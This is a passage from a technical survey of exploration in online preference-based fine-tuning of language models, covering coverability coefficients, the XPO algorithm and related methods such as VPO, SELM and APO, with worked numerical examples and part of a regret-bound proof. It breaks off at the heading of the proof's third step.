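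Xie and colleagues (2022) applied the argument to GOLF, an algorithm that Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi published in 2021. GOLF works with a class F of value functions, which predict the future reward from each state and action. In every round it keeps the functions that fit the data so far, picks the one that promises the highest total reward, and acts on it. With H steps per episode and total reward between 0 and 1, the regret is at most of order

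H · √(C_cov · T · log(TH|F|/δ) · log T).

In a contextual bandit with A actions, C_cov can be as large as A, and in general no algorithm can improve on the resulting √(A · T · log|F|) rate by more than logarithmic factors.

This version of coverability, C_cov, is defined over pairs of states and actions at each step. It is at most the number of such pairs, and often far smaller. In a video game, the states might be screen images, of which there are a huge number, while a small number of hidden game states determines what happens next. Xie and colleagues (2022) prove that C_cov depends on the hidden states and not on the images. Adding background events that the player can't influence doesn't raise it either.

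The GOLF theorem requires Bellman completeness in addition to low coverability. This means that if the learner uses any function in F as its prediction for the next step, the function this implies for the current step must also be in F. Completeness is stronger than realizability, and the 2022 paper leaves open whether coverability and realizability would suffice. When a whole response counts as one action, there is no next step, so completeness only requires F to contain the true reward. XPO also avoids the stronger condition at the token level, because the steps there are deterministic.

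Xie and colleagues (2022) also tried to weaken coverability itself. Some offline algorithms need data that cover only the best policy, not every policy in the class. The online counterpart would require only that some μ covers the best policy. Every problem meets this condition, since μ can be the distribution of the best policy's own behaviour, so the condition can't separate easy problems from hard ones.

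A weaker condition requires μ to cover only the places where some wrong value function would make a noticeable error. This works offline, but the paper gives a counterexample for online learning. The learner makes H binary choices, and exactly one sequence of choices earns a reward. Every wrong value function in the class makes an error somewhere along the rewarded path, so data from that path would identify the right function, and the coefficient for the weaker condition is at most H. But a learner that doesn't know the path gets zero reward until it finds it. With 20 choices there are about a million paths, and any algorithm needs a number of attempts exponential in H. The ordinary C_cov for this problem is also about a million, which reflects how hard the problem is.

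This example resembles text generation with a vocabulary of two tokens and a single good response. So C_cov can be small for a language model only if the policy class excludes most possible ways of writing.

### Learning about one response from another

Coverability treats every response as separate. Suppose 1,000 policies each always write a different response, so C_cov = 1,000, but the rewards are linear in 10 known features. A learner that has estimated the 10 weights can predict the reward of every response, including those it has never written, so C_cov overstates the difficulty by a factor of about 100.

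The Sequential Extrapolation Coefficient (SEC), from the same 2022 paper, takes this into account. Let ψ_t be the error function of the learner's fit in round t, which gives its error on each response. In the one-prompt setting, the SEC is the largest possible value of

Σ_t (E_{π_t}[ψ_t])² / max(1, Σ_{i<t} E_{π_i}[ψ_t²]),

over all sequences of policies and error functions from the given classes. The numerator is the squared average error on the current policy's responses, and the denominator is the total squared error on earlier ones. A round contributes much only if the fit is wrong now and was nearly right on everything before. If knowledge of old responses carries over to new ones, this can't happen often.

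Xie and colleagues (2022) prove that the SEC is at most of order C_cov log T, and that GOLF's regret bound still holds with the SEC in place of C_cov log T. Xie and colleagues (2024) define a version for preferences, in which ψ_t is the error in the reward difference between the current policy's response and the comparison response, and this version is also at most of order C_cov log T. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, up to normalisation, it is about d in the linear problems they study, ignoring logarithms. Their most general theorem uses the SEC and implies the coverability result.

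Older measures of exploration difficulty, based on the eluder dimension, can be large for easy problems where coverability is small. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi originally analyzed GOLF using the Bellman-Eluder dimension, which is based on average errors that can cancel. Xie and colleagues (2022) give a family of problems, with background noise that the learner can't influence, where C_cov is at most 6 but the Bellman-Eluder dimension grows in proportion to the number d of value functions. GOLF's regret on these problems grows only like √(T log d).

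Replacing average errors with squared errors fixes the cancellation, but the dimension still counts how many times an error exceeds a threshold and ignores by how much. In the earlier example, 1% of prompts have 100 possible answers. If only one of those answers is good, a learner may be wrong about nearly all 100, but each mistake lowers expected reward by at most 0.01 because the prompt is so rare. GOLF's regret is of order √T, or about 1,000 after a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. In a different problem, every round offers the same 100 options and one is better than the rest by 0.01. The squared dimension is about the same, but here no algorithm can avoid regret of order T^(2/3), or about 10,000. A bound based on this dimension can't distinguish the two problems, but one based on the SEC can, because the SEC weights each error by its size.

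### Long responses and flexible classes

For preferences, C_cov is defined over whole responses, or trajectories. In ordinary reinforcement learning, defining it over state-action pairs instead can give a far smaller number. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions each, and the state never depends on earlier actions. There are two state-action pairs per step but about a million possible trajectories. Xie and colleagues (2024) expect that algorithms based on the DPO loss need the trajectory version. For language models the two versions coincide, because the state is all of the text so far, so the last state and action together make up the whole response.

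If the class contains every possible policy, C_cov reaches the trivial bound |A|^H, where |A| is the size of the vocabulary. This is no better than the state counts in the older bounds. Restricting the class lowers C_cov, but it can still grow exponentially with H even when policies differ only slightly at each token. Suppose that at each position, whatever came before, a policy chooses between two tokens and can give the second any probability from 0 to 10%. The highest probabilities the two tokens can have are 1 and 0.1, which add up to 1.1. Multiplying over H positions gives C_cov = 1.1^H, which is about 14,000 for 100 tokens and 5 × 10^20 for 500.

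Under the V_max assumption, choosing π_ref as the covering distribution shows that C_cov is at most e^(V_max/β), a bound that doesn't depend on length. The bound is about 22,000 in the earlier example with V_max = 1 and β = 0.1. Xie and colleagues (2024) expect C_cov to be far below this bound when π_ref covers the class poorly, as in the example with two responses.

That expectation depends on the class. Suppose π_ref gives every response a probability below 1 in 22,000, as is usual for long texts, and the class contains, for each response, a policy that makes it 22,000 times likelier. The highest probabilities of the responses then add up to 22,000, and coverability is no smaller than concentrability. A network that developers could fine-tune to favour any chosen text would come close to this case. C_cov was small in the two-response example because there were only two responses. For open-ended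 text, it can be small only if the policies in the class are limited in what they can express, and nobody has described those limits for a real architecture precisely enough to calculate with them.

### Optimising coverage

Computing C_cov directly would mean finding, for every possible response, the highest probability that any setting of the weights gives it. Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, propose a related quantity that an algorithm can try to optimise. They look for a mixture p of policies whose combined behaviour covers that of every single policy, and score it by

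Ψ_ε(p) = the largest value, over π in Π, of E_π[d^π(τ) / (d^p(τ) + ε · d^π(τ))].

In this formula, ε is a small constant that limits the influence of responses the mixture almost never produces. Lower scores are better, and the lowest achievable score is the L1-coverability.

Unlike C_cov, the score averages the ratio over the policy's own responses instead of taking the worst one, and it requires a covering distribution that a mixture of policies can produce. In the class of 100 policies with a shared response, any mixture writes the shared response 90% of the time. An equal mixture gives each of the other responses a probability of 0.1%, so the worst ratio is 0.1/0.001 = 100, well above C_cov. The average ratio is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, which equals C_cov. Amortila and colleagues prove that L1-coverability never exceeds C_cov, so averaging always makes up for the restriction to mixtures.

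Later work doesn't always keep this distinction. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) takes its coverability coefficient from the XPO paper but requires the covering distribution to be a policy in the class. If the class contains only the 100 policies, that coefficient is infinite, because each policy gives zero probability to the others' responses. If the class also contains their mixtures, the coefficient is 100.

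The score is awkward to optimise because the policy π appears both in the ratio and in the average. Amortila and colleagues therefore optimise upper bounds on it. One of these starts from a known distribution μ with a finite worst-case ratio C, and builds the mixture one policy at a time. Each new policy maximises an ordinary reward,

μ(τ) / (d^{π_1}(τ) + … + d^{π_{t−1}}(τ) + C · μ(τ)),

which is high for outcomes that the earlier policies rarely reach. After 1/ε steps, an equal mixture of these policies has a score of at most 6C · log(2/ε). Any standard method for maximising reward can carry out the individual steps.

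A second upper bound replaces μ with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. This doesn't help with text, where every sequence of tokens leads to a different state and the bound grows with the number of possible texts.

In general the score depends on how the environment behaves, so a learner may be unable to evaluate the score before exploring. CODEX, the paper's main algorithm, repeatedly fits a model of the environment, computes a good mixture for that model, and collects data with the mixture. The data can then be used to optimise any reward chosen later. The number of episodes in its guarantee is polynomial in C_cov, but it grows as H^8 · C_cov³/ε⁴, and H^8 alone is 10^16 when H = 100. For a language model, the environment is already known, since it only appends tokens. The remaining difficulty is the maximum over all policies in the class.

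### Attempts to measure coverage

None of these papers reports a value of C_cov for a trained language model. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the substitutes practitioners use: estimated density ratios, leverage scores (which measure how unusual a data point's features are) and effective sample sizes. These give approximate information about a particular dataset.

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) measures coverage through features, in a setting where the learner chooses which items from a fixed pool to label. Its coefficient κ(ν) is the smallest c ≥ 1 for which c times the feature matrix of a reference distribution ν dominates that of the best policy in every direction. The learner can compute the matrix for ν but can't compute κ(ν), because it doesn't know the best policy. If the best policy uses a feature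 direction that is absent from the pool, κ(ν) is infinite, and no choice of items to label can supply the missing direction.

Other papers use the word "coverage" for a property of a single model. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) defines it as the probability that a pre-trained model assigns to high-quality responses, and argues that this coverage is necessary and sufficient for later training and Best-of-N (sampling N responses and keeping the best) to succeed. This definition is closer to concentrability than to coverability. If there are only two possible responses and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the better one, it has almost no coverage in this sense, though C_cov is at most 2. The two views are compatible if "later training" means methods that rely on what the model already tends to write, a reliance that deliberate exploration aims to remove.

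*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) measures coverage by pass@64, the percentage of tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the starting model scored 56.20%. Training with a reward that carried no information about the environment raised this to 87.23%, while training with correct information raised it to 83.94%. Correct information led to a higher success rate on a single attempt, 37.30% against 30.41%. Pass@64 is easy to measure, but it misses the cases where coverability matters most. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of solving a task on each attempt will solve it within 64 attempts only 0.006% of the time, so its score will look the same as that of a model that can't solve the task at all.

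## Choosing responses to compare, and the XPO algorithm

When coverability is low, the learner can be surprised only a limited number of times, but it must still find those surprises by choosing which two responses to show the labeller each round. The simplest rule is to sample both from the current policy, which can fail even when only two responses exist. XPO samples only one of them from the current policy and adds a term to the loss.

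### Online DPO

Online DPO, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the DPO loss in the online protocol. In each round, the learner draws both responses from the current policy π_t and refits the policy to all the pairs collected so far.

Iterative DPO does the same with a large batch of pairs from each policy and fewer updates. Xie and colleagues call both methods passive exploration, because the data varies only through random sampling. This is often enough, since the labels concentrate on responses the learner is likely to use, and theorists have proved strong guarantees under some conditions for learners that explore no further. But passive exploration can fail when π_ref almost never generates the best response.

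### Two responses and no progress

Xie and colleagues prove this with a single prompt and two responses. The common response has reward 1/2 and the rare one has reward 1. The reference policy generates the rare one with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)), and the policy class contains only π_ref and π⋆.

The learner starts at π_ref, so in round 1 it most likely draws the common response twice, and the labeller compares a text with itself. For such a pair, f_π is zero for every policy, so both policies have a log loss of 0.69 and the label carries no information. The learner then keeps π_ref, and the same thing probably happens in round 2. The chance that the rare response never appears in T rounds is (1 − ε)^(2T), which is about 37% when T = 1/(2ε) = ½ exp(1/(8β)).

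The policy is far from optimal throughout. Switching to the rare response would raise the reward by almost 1/2 and add a KL penalty of β log(1/ε) = 1/8, so the gap is close to 3/8 when ε is small. In the proposition, the gap is at least 1/8 for every β below (log 2)/8, or about 0.087.

| β | How often π_ref writes the rare response | Rounds that online DPO can waste |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8% | 6 |
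| 0.02 | 0.19% | about 260 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | about 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 72 billion | about 36 billion |

The reference policy changes from row to row. Lowering β for a fixed π_ref doesn't change the rare response's probability, but it makes even rarer responses worth reaching. The penalty for moving to a response of probability ε is β log(1/ε), so if the penalty is held at 1/8, ε can shrink exponentially in 1/β. Coverability is at most 2 in every row.

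The proof depends on how the learner breaks ties. Both policies fit the uninformative data equally well, and a learner that happened to pick π⋆ would succeed at once. But gradient descent would keep the current policy, since the loss has zero gradient on a pair of identical responses. Real models rarely write the same long text twice, so their comparisons are rarely this uninformative. A closer analogy is a model whose attempts to prove a theorem all use the same unpromising idea.

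Offline DPO and iterative DPO fail on this example too. Several empirical papers attribute offline DPO's weaker results to its lack of samples from the current policy. Online DPO has those samples and still fails on this example, so poor coverage by π_ref is a separate problem. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) reports a simulated bandit experiment that illustrates this problem, in which DPO collapsed to a local optimum while a policy with an exploration bonus found the best action.

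### XPO, line by line

XPO takes the number of rounds T, the penalty weight β and an exploration weight γ.

1. Set π_1 = π_ref and start with no data.
2. In round t, receive a prompt x_t. Draw one response y_t from the current policy π_t and a second response ỹ_t from π_ref.
3. Ask the labeller which is better, and add the labelled pair to the data.
4. Choose the next policy by minimising, over all π in Π,

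 L(π) + γ · [log π(ỹ_1 | x_1) + … + log π(ỹ_t | x_t)],

 where L is the DPO loss on all the pairs so far.
5. After T rounds, return the policy with the highest J_β among π_1, …, π_{T+1}.

The bracketed exploration term in line 4 is lower for policies that assign less probability to the responses sampled from π_ref. Setting γ = 0 recovers online DPO, except that the second response is still sampled from π_ref.

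In the counterexample with β = 0.02, if round 1 compares the common response with itself, the exploration term makes XPO select π⋆ for round 2. The DPO losses of π_ref and π⋆ are tied after that comparison, so any positive γ favors the policy that gives the common response a lower log-probability, which is −18.75 under π⋆ and −0.002 under π_ref. Xie and colleagues prove that, in general, XPO with γ proportional to β/√T needs a number of comparisons that is polynomial in C_cov, with no factor of exp(1/β).

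### Why the exploration term amounts to optimism

Optimism in the face of uncertainty, a principle from reinforcement learning theory, justifies pushing probability away from old responses to get novel ones. Under this principle, the learner acts on the most favourable view of the world that the data still allow. It either earns a high reward or, if that view is wrong, produces evidence against it.

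The exploration term encodes this because every policy implies a view of what is achievable. Let r_π be a reward function for which π would be the optimal policy, and V_π(x) the best value of J_β under that reward. The identity behind DPO then gives, for every response y,

V_π(x) = r_π(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)).

The left side doesn't depend on y, so the right side can be averaged over responses from π_ref:

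V_π(x) − E_ref[r_π(x, y)] = −β · E_ref[log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))].

The left side is now the improvement over an average reference response that would be possible if π were optimal. The right side grows as π gives less probability to reference responses. In the running example, π_ref writes a good response 1% of the time, good and bad responses have rewards 1 and 0, and β = 0.1. The implied improvement is then 0 for π = π_ref and 0.53 for π = π⋆.

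So line 4 looks for a policy that fits the labels and also implies that a lot of improvement is possible. Each extra unit of implied improvement offsets γ/β of log loss per round. The labels, through L, and the policies in the class determine which new responses gain the probability, not the term itself.

### Twenty rounds of the running example

The running example now uses γ = 0.01 and a policy class containing π_ref, π⋆ and a pessimistic policy π₋, which would be the right choice if the rare response were worse than the common one by 1. The first round compares the common response with itself, and the second compares the rare response with the common one. The table shows the quantity that XPO minimises after each round.

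| Policy | How often it writes the rare response | After round 1 | After round 2, if the rare response wins | After round 2, if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 1% | 0.693 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| π⋆ | 99.6% | 0.639 | 0.898 | 1.898 |
| π₋ | 1 in 2 million | 0.693 | 2.006 | 1.006 |

XPO uses π⋆ in round 2 and almost certainly generates the rare response, which is the better one. It wins the comparison with probability 73%, and the learner stays with π⋆. The other 27% of the time it loses by chance, and the learner switches to π₋.

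A learner with γ = 0 could now stay with π₋ for a long time. Nearly every pair would repeat the common response, and new evidence would arrive only when π_ref samples the rare one, which takes 100 rounds on average here and 268,000 in the counterexample with β = 0.01. With γ = 0.01, each further round adds 0.693 to all three totals and subtracts 0.054 from π⋆'s total alone. The lost comparison put π⋆ behind by exactly 1 in log loss. The exploration term has made up this difference after round 19, so XPO tries the rare response again in round 20.

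The same arithmetic shows why γ can't be large. Suppose the rare response is worse, so that π₋ is the best policy. Each test of the rare response now raises π⋆'s log loss relative to π₋'s by about 0.46 on average, and the exploration term offsets 0.054 per round. The two balance when the learner tests the rare response in about 12% of rounds. This rate doesn't fall over time, so regret grows in proportion to T. If γ were above roughly 0.085, the learner would keep preferring π⋆ however often the rare response lost. The frequency of these wasted tests is proportional to γ, so a γ of order 1/√T keeps their total number to order √T.

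### Where the second response should come from

Optimism works only if a wrong guess leads to data that shows it is wrong, so XPO compares a response from π_t with one from π_ref. If it drew both responses from π_t, it would move to π⋆ after round 1 and then compare the rare response with itself almost every time. If the rare response were bad, the labels would hardly ever show it.

Xie and colleagues state, without giving the proof, that sampling both responses from π_t can prevent adequate exploration at small β even when π_ref covers everything well. For example, suppose π_ref produces two responses equally often, and a few unlucky labels make the fitted implicit reward of the worse one higher by 1. At β = 0.1, the fitted policy produces the better response about once in 22,000 samples, so two samples from it differ about once in 11,000 rounds. If the second sample comes from π_ref instead,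 half of all pairs contain both responses.

The reference policy stays fixed, though, so a good learner eventually outperforms it. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) object to random second responses because the deliberately chosen response nearly always wins, so the label provides little information. Because the sigmoid flattens out, a label at a reward difference of 5 gives only about 1/38 as much information about that difference as a label at a tie. The loss of information is small when rewards span a narrow range.

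As a compromise, a variant of XPO draws the second response from a uniformly chosen earlier policy, so the second responses improve along with the learner but keep some variety. The exploration term must then use responses from the same mixture of past policies, and it can reuse ones already generated. The general theorem covers this variant through the Sequential Extrapolation Coefficient, but the guarantee is less complete because the lemma that bounds this coefficient by coverability requires the second response to come from a fixed policy. That policy need not be π_ref.

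*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) also pairs the current policy with a fixed baseline, but uses an explicit bonus that is large for responses the data cover poorly. In their language-model experiments, Xie and colleagues drew both responses from the current policy, even though their theory gives reason to avoid this.

### Minimising the objective

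The XPO loss is differentiable and can be implemented by changing one line of existing DPO code. Most earlier algorithms with comparable guarantees, including GOLF, have to solve a constrained optimization problem that is neither convex nor differentiable, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently in general.

XPO doesn't remove the difficulty entirely, because its theorem assumes that the learner finds the exact minimiser in line 4. The exploration term can make the objective non-convex even when log-probabilities are linear in known features, because log π is concave in the weights and XPO adds it with a positive sign. If the weights describe the implicit reward, the curvature of log π grows like 1/β², while the curvature of the DPO loss doesn't depend on β, so Xie and colleagues expect the optimisation to become harder as β shrinks. The objective is convex for β well above R_max. As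 β approaches zero, with a suitable γ, it approaches the older optimistic objectives that theorists consider intractable.

In the two-response problem, after a round that compares the common response with itself, only the exploration term has a gradient. The magnitude of this gradient with respect to the log-odds of the rare response is γ times the probability that the policy gives that response. At π_ref in the counterexample with β = 0.01, this is γ/268,000. Plain gradient descent therefore needs a number of steps proportional to 268,000 before the policy moves appreciably, although the exact minimiser would move at once. XPO saves labels here, but a naive implementation could need exponentially many gradient steps. In a neural network, responses share weights, so the effect on a rare response could be stronger or weaker than in this example.

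### VPO and SELM

Two other groups published almost the same exploration term in May 2024. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO; Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) fits the reward model by maximum likelihood, with a bonus for reward functions under which the best policy would score highly. On its own, this bonus has no maximum because the labels don't determine the absolute level of the rewards, so VPO sets the average reward of a chosen "calibration" policy to zero. The bonus then reduces to the average log-probability of the calibration policy's responses, by the derivation given above for XPO. It is the XPO term when the calibration policy is π_ref.

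This expression encourages exploration when more labels are coming. For offline data, where no more labels are coming, reversing its sign gives a pessimistic method. This method favors policies that imply little room for improvement, which keeps the learner near the calibration policy.

VPO draws both responses from the current policy. For rewards linear in d features, its regret bound is of order exp(2C + C/β) · √(κdT), where C bounds the size of the reward weights and κ is 1 if the calibration policy is π_ref. With C = 1, β = 0.1 and d = 10, the bound on average regret stays above 1 until about 2.6 × 10^11 rounds, even ignoring logarithmic factors. XPO's bound doesn't have this exponential dependence on 1/β. In simulated bandits, VPO with a well-chosen weight had slightly higher regret than plain maximum likelihood in the first 100 iterations, but lower regret in the long run. Mei and colleagues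 ran these simulations with β = 1 and β = 5, so the results don't test the small values at which passive exploration fails.

*Self-Exploring Language Models* (SELM; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same objective by adding the largest achievable reward, relative to π_ref, to the reward-fitting problem. Its practical algorithm departs from that objective in two ways. First, in each of three iterations, the model writes one response per prompt, a ranking model orders it with two responses from an existing dataset, and the learner keeps the best and worst of the three as its pair. Second, the model trained in each iteration becomes π_ref for the next. The exploration term therefore pushes the policy away from its latest version, and the KL penalty no longer ties it to the original model.

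Zhang and colleagues argue that DPO already favours unseen responses indiscriminately, because any policy that differs from π_ref must, on average, lower the log-probability of reference responses. They offer a theorem to show that the exploration term is more selective, because it reduces the probability of responses drawn from the policy that minimises implicit reward under a KL penalty. But by its definition, that policy is π_ref for any implicit reward. The theorem therefore restates what the term does and adds no evidence that it is selective.

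The regret bound in the second version of the SELM paper follows the XPO proof, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. It applies to an algorithm closer to XPO than to the one they ran. The bound assumes that |log(π/π_ref)| is at most R_max, and it grows with exp(R_max). XPO's corresponding assumption allows this log-ratio to reach V_max/β. If R_max is that large, the SELM bound as stated becomes exponential in 1/β.

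None of these terms directly depends on which responses the learner has already compared. Only the DPO loss distinguishes a rare response that the labeller has judged a thousand times from one that no labeller has seen. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this objection and computes its bonus from past comparisons, so the bonus is larger for kinds of response that the data cover poorly.

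### Asking about the most uncertain pair

An older idea is to measure uncertainty explicitly and ask about whatever is most uncertain. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) cites ten papers from 2023 to 2025 that actively select preference data. APO, a method from Das and colleagues, lets the learner choose the prompt as well as both responses.

APO assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features φ(x, y). Each comparison tests the weights in one direction, the difference between the two responses' features. The learner records these directions in a matrix H, which adds up the outer product of each difference with itself, weighted by the slope of the sigmoid at the fitted reward difference. The uncertainty of a candidate pair is then

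‖φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)‖, measured in the norm given by H⁻¹.

This uncertainty is large when earlier comparisons gave little information about the direction. In each round, APO requests a comparison for the prompt and pair of responses with the largest uncertainty, and at the end it picks the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. Ignoring logarithms and the size of the weights, its gap after T comparisons is of order d√(κ/T), where κ is the reciprocal of the sigmoid's slope at the largest possible reward difference. κ is 9.5, the factor given earlier, if differences reach 2, and 150 if they reach 5.

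Das and colleagues also prove that drawing prompts uniformly can leave a learner with a constant gap. Their example has N prompts, one of them unusual, and far fewer than N comparisons, so the learner most likely never sees the unusual prompt. The other prompts all test the same feature direction, and the weights that best fit those comparisons rank the two responses to the unusual prompt in the wrong order.

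The size of this effect depends on how one scores the policy. Das and colleagues use the worst prompt, where the gap is log(N − 1), or 13.8 for a million prompts. J_β averages over prompts, and the unusual one comes up one time in a million, so the average gap is 0.000014. The example matters for a developer who cares about rare but serious requests, but it has little bearing on average regret. APO has no regret bound, and because it chooses pairs only for their uncertainty, both responses may be bad. It therefore suits paid annotators better than users with real questions.

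Searching all pairs of possible texts for the most uncertain one is infeasible, so the practical version of APO selects from a fixed pool of pairs, using features from the model itself. On film-review sentiment with GPT-2, a reward model trained on 5% of the pool chosen this way was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. On dialogue data with Gemma 2B, the final policy won 60% of comparisons against a policy trained on randomly selected pairs. For the dialogue test, Das and colleagues built a training pool in which more than half the pairs were near-ties, and they say that random selection is more likely to do badly on such a pool. Selecting from a fixed pool reduces the number of labels needed for existing responses, but it doesn't generate new ones, as XPO is designed to do.

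### Randomised exploration

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the search for the most uncertain or most optimistic option with a random draw. They too assume a reward linear in d features. In each round, their learner:

1. fits the reward weights by maximum likelihood;
2. draws new weights from a Gaussian centred on the fit, which is wide in directions that the data have tested little;
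3. trains a policy to maximise the reward with the drawn weights, using any standard reinforcement learning method;
4. compares a response from this policy with one from the previous round's policy.

The draw overestimates the best achievable reward with at least a constant probability, so the learner is optimistic often enough without solving an optimistic optimisation problem. The bound on its regret, averaged over both policies in the pair, is of order √(κd³T), ignoring logarithms. The randomness makes this bound larger than those of optimistic methods by a factor of about √d. Because the opponent is the previous policy, both responses improve over time, and this bound, unlike XPO's, includes the regret of both policies.

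A second version reduces the demands on labellers. It collects unlabelled pairs until the determinant of the matrix of tested directions, a measure of total information, has grown by a fixed factor. It then selects pairs for labelling one at a time, always adding the pair that raises the determinant most. This is a greedy form of D-optimal design, a standard criterion in experimental statistics. Updating the matrix after every choice keeps a batch from filling with near-copies of one informative pair. This can happen in the practical version of APO, which updates its matrix only between batches. If the determinant must double each time, and the features and regularisation are of size about 1, then 10,000 rounds with d = 10 need at most about 100 batches. Labellers can work through each batch in parallel.

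Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that, in the worst case, regret of order √T still requires a number of labels proportional to T. In their experiment, a simulated cart-and-pole balancing task with synthetic labels, choosing pairs by experimental design gave the highest reward with far fewer queries. They didn't test language models, where the method would need a compact set of features. With the 768 features in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, d³ would be about 4.5 × 10^8, and the bound on average regret would stay above 1 for at least that many rounds.

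## The regret bound for XPO, step by step

The XPO theorem bounds how many comparisons deliberate exploration needs. Xie and colleagues assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that π⋆ belongs to Π, and that |β log(π/π_ref)| never exceeds V_max for any policy in the class. They set the exploration weight to

γ = c · β / ((V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max)) · √(log(|Π|T/δ) / (T · C_cov)),

where c is a fixed constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy π̂ that XPO produces in T rounds then satisfies, up to another constant,

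J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π̂) ≲ (V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √(C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T).

The proof bounds the average gap over the T rounds, so multiplying that bound by T gives a regret bound that grows like √T, up to logarithms. Xie and colleagues (2022) proved a bound of nearly the same form for GOLF, which observes rewards directly. When a whole response counts as one action, learning from comparisons adds only the factor (V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) and an extra √(log T).

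### Rounds needed for a given accuracy

Solving for T, and leaving out the logarithms of T and δ, a gap of ε takes about

(V_max + R_max)² · e^(4R_max) · C_cov · log|Π| / ε²

comparisons. Doubling C_cov doubles this number, and so does squaring the number of policies. The exponential factor is 55 when R_max = 1 and about 490 million when R_max = 5, though later algorithms avoid it.

The running example has three policies, R_max = V_max = 1 and C_cov of about 2. With δ = 0.01 and the hidden constant set to 1, the theorem guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after about 440 million comparisons. The logarithms contribute a factor of about 10,000 to that number. Choosing between two responses would not require so many comparisons, so the theorem is much more informative about growth rates than about how many labels are actually needed.

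The weight β appears in γ but not in the bound, whereas online DPO can fail for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds on the two-response counterexample. On that problem, XPO is guaranteed to bring the gap below 1/8 after about 260 million rounds, again with the constant set to 1. Online DPO is proven to fail for longer than that only when β is below about 0.006.

Because the bound has no factor of exp(1/β), β can shrink as T grows. Xie and colleagues use this to turn the theorem into a bound on plain expected reward. But the class Π may have to change with β, since it must contain the π⋆ for that β. As β falls, the policies in a class usually become more deterministic and overlap less, so C_cov can rise.

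### Step 1: splitting the gap in two

Let u_π(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y), the policy's implicit reward minus the true reward. By the definition of J_β,

J_β(π) = −E_π[u_π].

For π⋆, the identity behind DPO makes u equal to −V⋆(x) for every response, so its average is the same whichever policy writes the responses. In particular, J_β(π⋆) = −E_ref[u_π⋆]. Subtracting the two expressions, then adding and subtracting E_ref[u_π], gives

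J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π) = E_ref[β log π − β log π⋆] + (E_π[u_π] − E_ref[u_π]).

This is an exact equality. The first part is the possible improvement over π_ref minus the improvement that π implies, which can be called the missed improvement. The second part is a prediction error, because it is zero if the implicit reward is correct up to an offset for each prompt.

The table applies the formula to the running example, where β = 0.1 and π_ref generates the rare response 1% of the time. In each row, one response has reward 1 and the other has 0.

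| How often the policy writes the rare response | The rare response is really | Gap | Missed improvement | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (π_ref) | better | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 1 in 2 million | better | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 99.6% | worse | 1.45 | −0.52 | 1.97 |

The policy in the second row almost never produces the response it is wrong about, so its prediction error is tiny. More labels on its own responses would hardly help, but the exploration term acts directly on the missed improvement. The policy in the third row is too optimistic, so its missed improvement is negative and its whole loss comes from prediction error. Labels on its own responses soon reveal that error.

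### Why the learner needs a baseline response

Suppose the learner pairs a response y from π with a response ỹ from π_ref to the same prompt. The prediction error is then the average of

f_π(x, y, ỹ) − (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ)),

which is the error in a predicted reward difference. Comparisons carry information about exactly this. They carry none about E_π[u_π] by itself, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes u_π but no label probability.

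Optimism also needs a baseline, because without one the learner could always increase the value it expects by raising every reward. VPO's calibration policy solves this problem. The preference algorithm in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) prevents it by subtracting an estimate of π_ref's value under the same reward function. XPO needs no separate estimate, since its exploration term already measures the implied improvement over π_ref.

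### Step 2: trading new errors for old ones

Write B_t for the prediction error in round t, and S_t for the total squared error of π_t's reward differences on pairs like those in earlier rounds. The learner has trained π_t on the earlier pairs, so it can keep S_t small. B_t concerns a response it is about to write. The potential argument for coverability connects the two:

Σ_t B_t² / max(V_max², S_t) ≤ constant · C_cov · log T.

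The left side is at most the Sequential Extrapolation Coefficient for preferences. In the proof, unfamiliar responses contribute at most 32 · C_cov to it, and familiar ones contribute the part that grows with log T.

A fixed baseline keeps the cost at C_cov even though the data consist of pairs. To see how new a pair is, the proof divides its probability in round t by its total probability in earlier rounds:

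π_t(y)π_ref(ỹ) / (π_1(y)π_ref(ỹ) + … + π_{t−1}(y)π_ref(ỹ)).

The factor π_ref(ỹ) cancels, leaving only the ratio for y. If the second response came from a changing policy, the factor would not cancel, and the learner might have to cover all pairs of responses.

Next, the proof separates the two quantities in the ratio. For any η > 0, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

B_t ≤ (1/(2η)) · B_t²/max(V_max², S_t) + (η/2) · (V_max² + S_t).

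Summed over all rounds, the first term is at most of order C_cov · log T/η. The second term is η/2 times the squared error on old pairs. Step 3 bounds a weighted sum of S_t and the missed improvement, so the proof needs S_t itself. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality would be the more obvious tool, but it would leave a square root of S_t.

### Step 3: what each update guarantees

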